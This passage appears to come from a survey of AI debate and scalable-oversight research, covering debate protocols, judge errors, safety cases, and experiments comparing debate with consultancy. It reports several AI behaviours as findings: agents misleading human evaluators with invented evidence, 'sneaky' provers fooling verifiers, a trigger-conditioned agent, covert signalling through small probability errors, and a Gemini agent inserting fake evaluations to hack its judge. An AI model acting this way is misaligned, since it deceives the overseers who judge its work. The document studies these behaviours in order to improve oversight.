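Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by requiring the agent to write out its whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. The opponent reads all of it and names a step that is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. For example, an agent that drafts a contract also has to write out the reasoning a careful lawyer could have used to approve each clause. This could take thousands of pages, but a person would read only a few sentences.

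An honest opponent can defeat an obfuscated argument by going through its steps one by one. For example, an agent that claimed the number RSA-2048 was prime would have to write out more divisions than it could ever complete.

The method is called *doubly efficient* because it limits the work of both the honest agent and the judge. The honest agent needs only a reasonable amount of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

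People don't always agree about a clause, and a dishonest agent could exploit this. In a long chain of uncertain judgements, it could choose an unlikely answer at every step, so that each step looked possible but the result was absurd. The protocol prevents this by taking the choice away from the agent. The agent states what share of people would accept the clause, say 70%. Both agents then supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine whether the argument continues as if people had accepted it, so neither agent can control the outcome alone. If the opponent thinks 70% is wrong, it can stop the debate, and the judge then asks people.

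The guarantee also requires that small errors in these percentages have a limited effect on the final answer, measured by a number K. If every percentage is off by a small amount, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K times that amount.

The constant here is large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with its constants. When the opponent stops the debate, the judge collects 192d² log 100 samples of the disputed judgement, where d is 150K rounded up. Even with K = 1, that is about 20 million human judgements. Researchers rarely try to keep constants small in proofs like this, and a practical version would use far fewer judgements, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

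Writing the explanations takes even more work, because a coding agent would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. In an ordinary debate, the two sides can go straight from a function to one call inside it, and from there to the version of one library. The method also covers only actions that have a complete argument a person could check. The security agent that learned from millions of logs that a certain rhythm of traffic is risky may not have such an argument for its actions.

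### Saying how likely each part is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes the opponent's task. The opponent now only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the error.

1. The first agent, called the *prover*, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into a few subclaims.
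2. The second agent, the *estimator*, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

At the end, the prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if the prover named the direction of that error correctly, and otherwise loses in proportion to it. The estimator's reward is the opposite. In earlier rounds, before a person has judged anything, the reward depends on whether the estimator's probabilities for the parts are consistent with its probability for the whole.

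Suppose a prover's argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither agent knows which. The estimator can say that the argument as a whole fails and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true (nine times out of ten) and loses 0.9 when it is false (one time out of ten). The prover's average gain from the obfuscated argument is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, even though neither agent has found the error.

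But a dishonest estimator can say the same about a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true, the prover gains 0.1 whichever one it picks, so the estimator loses only 0.1 for being completely wrong about the whole argument. With more levels, the estimator can make its error on each subclaim even smaller.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. An argument that needs all ten subclaims to be right has ρ = 10, because ten 10% risks can add up to certain failure. An argument that a drug works because two-thirds of the studies support it has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority.

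Their theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable, it can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness.** For every prover, there is an estimator that keeps it from gaining more than a negligible amount, on average, from wrong answers. This holds whether or not the argument is stable.

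So an unstable argument may lose even if it is correct, but it doesn't give a dishonest prover a way to win. This is safer than the reverse. The stability requirement still excludes many arguments, including most mathematical proofs, which fail if a single step is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof assistant and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. A coding agent would need enough tests that doubt about any one of them hardly mattered.

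The guaranteed reward can be very small. With three levels, it is 1/256 when ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ = 10. The paper describes the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but the bound grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. An early version of the theorem defined stability wrongly, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

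Both parts of the theorem concern average rewards, so a single debate can still end with the wrong verdict. That is acceptable in training, where a reward has to favour correct answers only on average, but the theorem is much less reassuring for a programmer deciding whether to approve one deletion.

### When the judge is wrong

In theory, the judge of a debate needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a debate in which one agent writes down the result of every step in a computation and the other names a step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, this is log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps.

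The paper's conclusion mentions about 20 queries for a million-bit input. That number is the minimum for a question that depends on every bit, and a long computation needs somewhat more. The result also assumes agents with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't deal with obfuscated arguments.

If a judge reads only 33 bits, each one matters. If she misreads 1% of bits at random, she makes at least one mistake in 28% of debates. Checking twice reduces these mistakes, but it doesn't help if she makes the same mistake every time.

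Debaters can also look for mistakes that the judge makes every time. Suppose an honest agent writes out a correct argument with 500 steps, and the judge would wrongly reject 1% of such steps because they conflict with something she believes. The argument then has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one of these steps, and a dishonest opponent needs to challenge only that one. The theorems don't count this as a failure because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes that, in practice, revealing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

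In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by whether they agree with the conclusion. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and training people to judge. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps only if its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

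If nine jurors are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time. But if the debaters find a question that each juror gets right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time, worse than a single juror. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a related argument by Voudouris and colleagues that a judge's accuracy on the worst claims debaters can lead her to is what matters, not her average accuracy.

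Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to build such errors into the theory. He assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. His protocol lets the opponent tamper with some of the human judgements, so an agent presumably has to find an argument that doesn't depend on any small number of them. This requirement is similar to stability, and it would penalise a chain of 500 steps in the same way.

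The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wants assumptions that experiments can verify, but many of the questions people would put to a judge have no independent source of right answers to check hers against. This objection seems strong. Researchers can measure a judge's errors on questions with known answers, but they then have to assume she does about as well on the others.

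### From a winning strategy to a safe agent

Even if honesty is a winning strategy, a developer would still need reasons to believe that the trained agent is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for debate and lists what such a case would need.

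- **A solution to obfuscated arguments**, which prover-estimator debate provides only for stable ones.
- **Good human input**, so that the judgements at the bottom of each debate are sound.
- **Exploration guarantees.** An honest strategy that wins does no good if training never finds it. The agent has to try enough alternatives.
- **Online training.** The developer keeps training the agent on debates about what it does after release.

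The first three, together with debate, are meant to ensure that the reward favours the behaviour people want. Online training is meant to keep the agent behaving that way, and UK AISI claims this only for low-stakes settings. The agent that behaves well until someone factors RSA-2048 shows why the stakes matter. It would do well in every debate until the factors appeared, then start to lose. Training would correct it, but only after it had done some harm. This is tolerable if the agent deletes a few files that people can restore, but not if its first harmful action is a catastrophe.

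Too little exploration during training is a worry even if neither agent has a hidden plan. Irving and colleagues describe how two agents might learn to be honest, gradually forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first lie that reappears. A binary verdict also encourages agents to take risks. A Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight, and an agent that is losing a debate may similarly try a lie that will probably fail, because a failed lie is no worse than any other loss. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give a graded score instead, so that a failed lie scores lower than an honest defeat.

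Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) conclude in the full paper that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the approach from the standpoint of safety engineering. In industries where failures kill people, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify a finished system.

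Correct verdicts don't guarantee honest explanations either. Holland and colleagues point out that an agent can often choose among several true arguments, any of which would win. For example, it could show that deleting old_build is a mistake by pointing to the failed backup or by praising a cloud service that would make the deletion unnecessary, and it might always choose the one that advertises the service. In the doubly-efficient protocol, the judge tolerates errors of up to 1/(4d) in the agent's stated percentages, which is 1/600 when K = 1. An agent could raise or lower thousands of percentages slightly to convey something unrelated to the question, and still win. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for small errors that persist in the same direction over many rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits how much an agent can convey through such errors, but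 the agent can still choose which true things to say.

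## Do judges decide better with an opponent than with one agent's explanation?

In theory, an opponent can point out facts that an agent has reason to leave out. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by having AI models or people argue about a question in front of a judge and counting how often the judge answers correctly. The researchers don't use the verdicts to train the models, so the results show how an opponent affects a judge's decisions but not what agents would learn if those decisions became their reward.

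These experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single agent argues for one answer and the judge, who can often ask it questions, decides whether to believe it. This is how the experiments model an agent explaining its own action. When a coding agent told the programmer that deleting old_build was completely safe, it was acting as a consultant and she was its judge.

### Who chooses the consultant's answer?

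A coding agent explains an action it chose itself, and that action is usually right because the agent is fairly good at the task. In most experiments, researchers assign the consultant an answer that is wrong half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it is.

Suppose that after hearing one agent's case, a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, she decides correctly 65% of the time. If the agent chooses which answers to argue for and is right 88% of the time, she decides correctly 84% of the time, though she is no better at spotting mistakes.

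In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed letting the agent choose which answer to argue for. The agent earns a reward equal to the judge's confidence that the answer is right. After training, the developer uses the answer that the agent picks.

Suppose an agent chooses which answer to defend and can predict how convincing it can make each one. It will argue for the correct answer whenever it can make that answer more convincing, even if it is inclined to mislead the judge. For example, if its best argument for the correct answer would score 0.7 and its best argument for the incorrect one 0.6, it defends the correct answer every time. The judge doesn't need to recognise 0.6 as a suspiciously low score, as she would if the researchers had picked the answer. But if the agent can make the incorrect answer more convincing, it defends that answer every time,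 while an agent assigned an answer at random would defend the correct one half the time.

Open consultancy can even beat debate when the judge is erratic. Roger supposes that the correct answer's convincingness averages ε and the incorrect answer's averages −ε, each with random noise of standard deviation σ. If ε is a tenth of σ, the correct side wins only 56% of debates. In open consultancy, an agent that can't predict the noise does best by always arguing for the correct answer, so the developer always gets the right one. However, a researcher who had run debate experiments pointed out in reply that a debater trained to choose its own answer would have the same incentive.

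The same researcher gave a sensible reason for assigning answers at random. If an agent is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, so it is hard to measure how much she learned from its arguments. Starting from even odds makes this easier to measure. Random assignment is therefore useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how well an overseer would do with an agent that explains its own choices.

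Akbir Khan, another debate researcher, objected that nobody has shown that c_c > c_i holds in consultancy. He said he could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who read only one might accept it, whereas in a debate she would compare the two. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable agents, but said that experiments would have to show when the difference starts to matter.

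### What hidden texts contributed

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates between people significantly improved the accuracy of human judges. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with strong human debaters. But debate was ineffective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

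*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first strong result with AI debaters. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see. The 21 human judges had passed a training phase, and their test set had 153 questions.

| Help for the judge | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
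| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant, wrong half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also generated up to 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. The AI judge became more accurate as debaters got more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. However, these consultants had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

Much of debate's success probably came from hiding the story from the judge. Software checked every quotation against the story, and the judge was told to trust only quotations that matched, so debaters could choose their evidence but not invent it, much like the advocates in Milgrom and Roberts's theory. If a consultant left out an inconvenient sentence, the judge could not find it, but in a debate, the opponent could quote it. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

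Kenton and colleagues tested debate more widely, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In some tasks, the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. In others, such as mathematics and logic problems, the judge had everything the debaters had. Across the tasks, judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant was assigned its answer. On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest also did better with debate than with no help, though judges who could read the article did better still.

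When no article was hidden from the judge, debate had little advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Among the judges weaker than the debaters, GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and Gemma 7B, the weakest, did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, also did worse. So the early successes seem to have come largely from debaters finding evidence in articles the judges couldn't read.

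Kenton and colleagues then selected the runs in which the agent happened to defend the answer it would have chosen itself. The agent's choice was right on 84% of the text questions without an article and 88% of those with one. Judges found a lone consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the agent had an opponent, judges accepted somewhat fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones.

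On questions with an article, judges were still more accurate overall with the lone consultant, because it was usually right and they usually believed it. An overseer who only wants the right answer today might reasonably prefer that. But rewarding an agent for convincing a judge is a poor way to train it when it has no opponent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the agent is right 85% of the time. A judge who accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, decides correctly 78% of the time. If an opponent leads her to accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, her accuracy falls to 75.5%. But if the agent gets a reward of 1 each time she accepts its answer, a right answer now earns 0.3 more on average than a wrong one, whereas without the opponent both earn the same.

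These agents hadn't been trained to persuade anyone. Roger noted in a comment on an Alignment Forum post about the results that they don't show whether an agent trained to persuade would still do best by arguing for what it believes.

### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with open consultancy on tasks where the judge could see everything. One agent, the proposer, attempted either a programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

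The proposer defended only its own solution in both consultancy and debate. In consultancy, it argued alone. In debate, a critic running on the same model first said whether it agreed with the solution, which it was free to do, and then both argued for two rounds.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly even if most solutions are right.

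| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Gain over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Wrong approvals as a share of all verdicts, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | about 980 programming | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | about 120 puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 120 puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7% → 18.5% |
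| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | about 980 programming | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | about 980 programming | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

In the three pairings with large gains, the judges approved far fewer wrong solutions and didn't reject more of the right ones. The puzzle results are less precise because there were so few puzzles.

The most useful comparison is between a judge that read only the solution and one that also read the proposer's defence of it. Of the 119 puzzle solutions that Claude Opus 4.5 judged in these comparisons, 72 were right and 47 wrong. Its error rates imply these approval rates:

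| What Claude Opus 4.5 read | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| The solution and the proposer's defence | 96% | 70% | 26 points |
| The full debate | 99% | 47% | 52 points |

The defence made the judge more accurate overall, because most solutions were right and the judge had been rejecting too many of them. But the defence raised approval of right and wrong solutions by about the same amount. If the proposer were rewarded for approval, explaining its solution would greatly increase its reward, but the extra reward for being right would barely change. The critic doubled the gap in approval between right and wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash also approved more solutions of both kinds after reading a defence. On the programming problems, the defence changed many verdicts but had little effect on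 the overall error rate.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. First, the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the unaided judge, and in the weakest Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. Models found checking easier than solving in all five pairings, so that alone isn't enough.

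Second, the judge has to check what the critic says. In one programming problem, the program had to return a tree whose branch sizes added up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge tried a few easy examples and approved a faulty program. With a critic, it learned that some totals are impossible, worked through a small case of its own and saw that the program returned a tree with a total of 5 instead of the requested 3.

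In a similar case, the critic correctly told the gpt-oss judge that a program failed when its input was zero. But the judge wrongly claimed that the program contained a line to handle that case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

In the successful pairings, judges did some of their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed from full debates. For the gpt-oss judge, this share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. Having an opponent in the exchange seems to have made these two judges check less. However, Claude Opus labelled the transcripts, and no person checked its labels. Both conditions also failed in the same two of the five pairings, so the results can't show whether either condition matters without the other.

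A critic helps most when the judge would do badly without one. When Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge simpler instructions, its gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Using the larger Qwen3.5-122B as the judge cut the gain to 3.3 points, and making both changes cut it to 1.9, which could be chance. In each case, the judge got better at evaluating solutions without a critic, while its score with one barely changed.

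### One critique is nearly enough

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, judges that read only the solution and this message agreed with judges that read the full debate in 94–99% of cases, and their scores did not differ significantly. For the Gemini pairing, stopping after the first message cut the cost from about $0.49 to $0.13 a puzzle. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. had also found that extra rounds made little difference.

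Adding text from the other side did not substitute for an opponent. Elasky and colleagues had two independent consultants each defend their own solution to programming problems. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, the score rose by 2.1 points, which could be chance, and with Qwen3-4B it fell by 5.6 points.

A single critique is therefore easy to add to an agent's explanation. But the successful judges scored within 3 points of their critics, so they would have done about as well by copying the critic's verdict. They also shared their critics' weaknesses. For example, the Claude critic endorsed about half of the wrong puzzle solutions, and the judge approved 47% of them.

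Critics also invent faults. On programming problems, they objected to a correct solution in 3.0% to 10.7% of all cases. In one case, the critic skipped a step when tracing the program, then repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. Such errors were much rarer on puzzles, perhaps because a judge can check a claim about a rule against several examples. These critics had no particular reason to invent faults, and rebuttals may matter more when a critic gains by doing so.

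Testing whether debate helps judges requires reliable answers to compare their verdicts with. In earlier debates that Elasky and Nakasako ran on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of the solutions that counted as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The main cause was faulty tasks. A later review found a problem in the description or tests of 57% of the 1,140 tasks. In one task, the description implied a list of ten dates, but the test expected nine. The debaters and the judge followed the description, so the test marked them wrong.

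### People who read a debate

Elasky and colleagues had no human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people in five experiments for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft, and each question had one true and one false statement.

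Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence. They then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
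| Average confidence, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The consultant changed a larger share of minds and made people more confident, but it moved them about equally towards truth and falsehood. This was partly due to the experiment's design, because Carro and colleagues made the consultant defend the false statement half the time. If Claude had chosen its own side, people who believed it would probably have been right much more often.

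The gain from debate was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The debate group started with accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Afterwards it was nine percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors. The difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy is clearer, at about 2.1 standard errors.

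Two other experiments also tested the effect of reading a debate, since participants judged it before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% among 127 people in one experiment, and from 50% to 54% among 105 in the other. Adding these to the original 92 participants gives 157 correct answers out of 324 before the debate and 190 after it. That is a gain of about ten percentage points, which seems a better estimate than the sixteen from the original 92 alone. The discussions added almost nothing to accuracy, though they made people more confident.

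Another group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. They may have learned something general about the topic, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Why the results for AI judges differ

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges, with each debate in two orders. These are the results for judges that answered from their own knowledge:

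| Judge | Verdicts | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 198 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 198 | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 196 | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 198 | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 190 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 200 | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 200 | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | about 200 | 72.3% | 47.5% |

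Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Consultancy didn't help Claude Sonnet 4 either, as its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% over 192 verdicts.

Some of the small models were mostly responding to the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Their losses therefore mainly show that they were unfit to judge a debate.

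The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could improve their accuracy only a little. To create more room for improvement, Carro and colleagues told judges to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so it is unclear whether these changes came from the debate or from how each model interpreted its instructions.

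In contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that debate produced gains of 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of their five pairings. Carro and colleagues instead compared each judge's answers before and after. This difference in method doesn't explain the difference in results, because adding the critic's first message to a bare solution also raised the same three judges' scores by 14 to 19 points.

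The tasks were also very different. A judge can trace a program or compare a rule with the example grids, but it can't use a debate transcript to check whether a fusion experiment produced 59 megajoules. Carro and colleagues provided no verified quotations, so their debaters could invent supporting details, and the judge had to rely on what it already knew.

The most important difference may be who chose the sides. Elasky and colleagues' critic objected only when it thought a solution was wrong, and the Gemini critic judged 91% of the puzzles correctly, so its objection was strong evidence even before the judge read the reasons. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, one debater always had to attack the true statement, so its disagreement was no evidence of an error. Kenton and colleagues also assigned the sides, and also found little benefit over unaided judging when the judge could see everything.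 Their models were much older, though, and nobody has yet varied how sides are chosen while keeping the models and tasks the same.

If this explanation is right, much of the gain came from a capable model's honest second opinion, and less from the contest between two agents. A developer could lose that benefit by rewarding the critic for winning, because the reward would also encourage convincing objections to correct solutions. The judge would then learn less from the critic's objections.

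## What do agents learn when they are trained to convince a judge?

Elasky and colleagues didn't train their models, so they couldn't test how agents and critics would change if the judge's verdict became their reward. Other researchers have trained agents by rewarding them for a judge's approval, mostly on questions with known answers, so they could check whether the agents became more accurate or only more convincing.

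### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model on what people approve of. Asking a person to score every output would take too long, so developers usually train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings and use its predictions as the agent's reward.

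In one task, the agent answered a two-choice question about a passage several thousand words long and wrote an argument for its answer. The researchers trained it once with a reward model based on people's ratings of such arguments. They trained it again with one based on the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. In the other task, the agent wrote programs. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the agent for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

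Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
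| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the agent got wrong both before and after training. The agent's accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first case, people ended up wrong 58.5% of the time about a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing. At least 71% of the evaluators got worse in each case, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

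Before training, the agent's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and the evidence, some of it invented, was more plausible. The programming agent's programs became harder to read, and faulty ones could pass all the tests that evaluators wrote for them, even though evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs than before (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). This agent wrote no explanations, so an agent can also learn to make the action itself look right.

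When Wen and colleagues rewarded the agent for being correct instead, its accuracy improved and its wrong outputs misled people much less often. This is good evidence that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. They also used a probe to look inside the model for signs that an output was wrong. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. In this study, the probe did little better than guessing, perhaps because the model had no internal sign that its answers were wrong.

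These were small models with about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time. A stronger agent might find it easier to win approval by being right.

### Training the judge as well

If an agent learns to exploit a judge's mistakes, the developer can train the judge on those mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. The judge was a small model that had used about a thousandth of the agent's computing power in its initial training. Each round of the game had three steps:

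1. The researchers trained the judge to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They trained the agent in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for correct solutions that the judge rated highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for *incorrect* solutions that the judge rated highly.
3. They added the new solutions to the judge's training data and started again.

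The sneaky agent needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the judge. The helpful agent solved more problems, and people with 45 seconds per solution got better at telling whether its solutions were correct, even though nobody had trained the agent on human judgements. Solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people. In a pilot study, people also found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws.

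Rewarding convincing explanations doesn't produce correct actions, and explanations don't become informative when only correctness is rewarded. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), an agent trained only to be right wrote longer and longer solutions that eventually became mostly unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking those from less heavily trained agents.

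The helpful agent's solutions were checkable, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as an agent trained purely for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two agents' accuracies at about 60% and 80%. Kim and Lee avoided this loss by training one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small judge could check, while keeping the same answers. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. A single agent trained to do both jobs was right 22.3% of the time.

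That comparison may make the method look better than it is, since the single agent had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Their method resembles Christiano's proposal to have a second model write the explanations, but his extractor had to report the information the agent had. Kim and Lee's rewriter only has to produce a checkable argument for the same answer, even if the solver reached that answer another way.

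The judge's size also mattered. With a judge ten times smaller than usual, training became unstable and produced weak agents. With a judge as large as the agent, the agent solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to check and the judge didn't become harder to fool in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that an agent can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge similar to itself. If so, those mistakes would be learnable in the sense that Friedl and colleagues describe, and so worth exploiting.

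Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for the judge's score, whether or not the solution was correct. They continued each round until the agent's accuracy fell below 20%, then trained the judge on examples from that round. Accuracy generally took longer to fall that far in later rounds, and with some judges it stayed above 20% for 8,000 training steps. However, in another pilot study, which had design flaws, people became no better at judging the solutions.

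All of these methods need problems with known answers, because the judge learns from them. A developer who has the answers can simply reward the agent for getting them right, but the game also trains it to write solutions that people can check. That may carry over to problems she has no answers for, though nobody tested this.

In a third line of early work, researchers trained agents to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became four percentage points more accurate after the agents had trained to win. But half the time the researchers assigned an agent a wrong answer to defend, so the result doesn't show whether training to win leads an agent to choose better answers.

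### One agent and a judge that never changes

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested what agents learn when they are trained to convince a judge, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The agent was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the tasks were difficult competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

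In the simplest version, the agent wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. The judge evaluated each solution eight times, and the agent's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The judge's weights never changed. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The agent started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

Training the agent to convince the judge at first made it better at mathematics, and its accuracy on those problems rose to a peak of 72.6%. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth.

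The agent was instructed to write clearly for a judge that might be less capable. But it learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and insert text made to look like someone else's evaluation of its work. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it began to accept claims that the agent hadn't justified. The judge checked less because of how the agent had learned to write its solutions, not because anyone had trained it to.

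### Adding a critic

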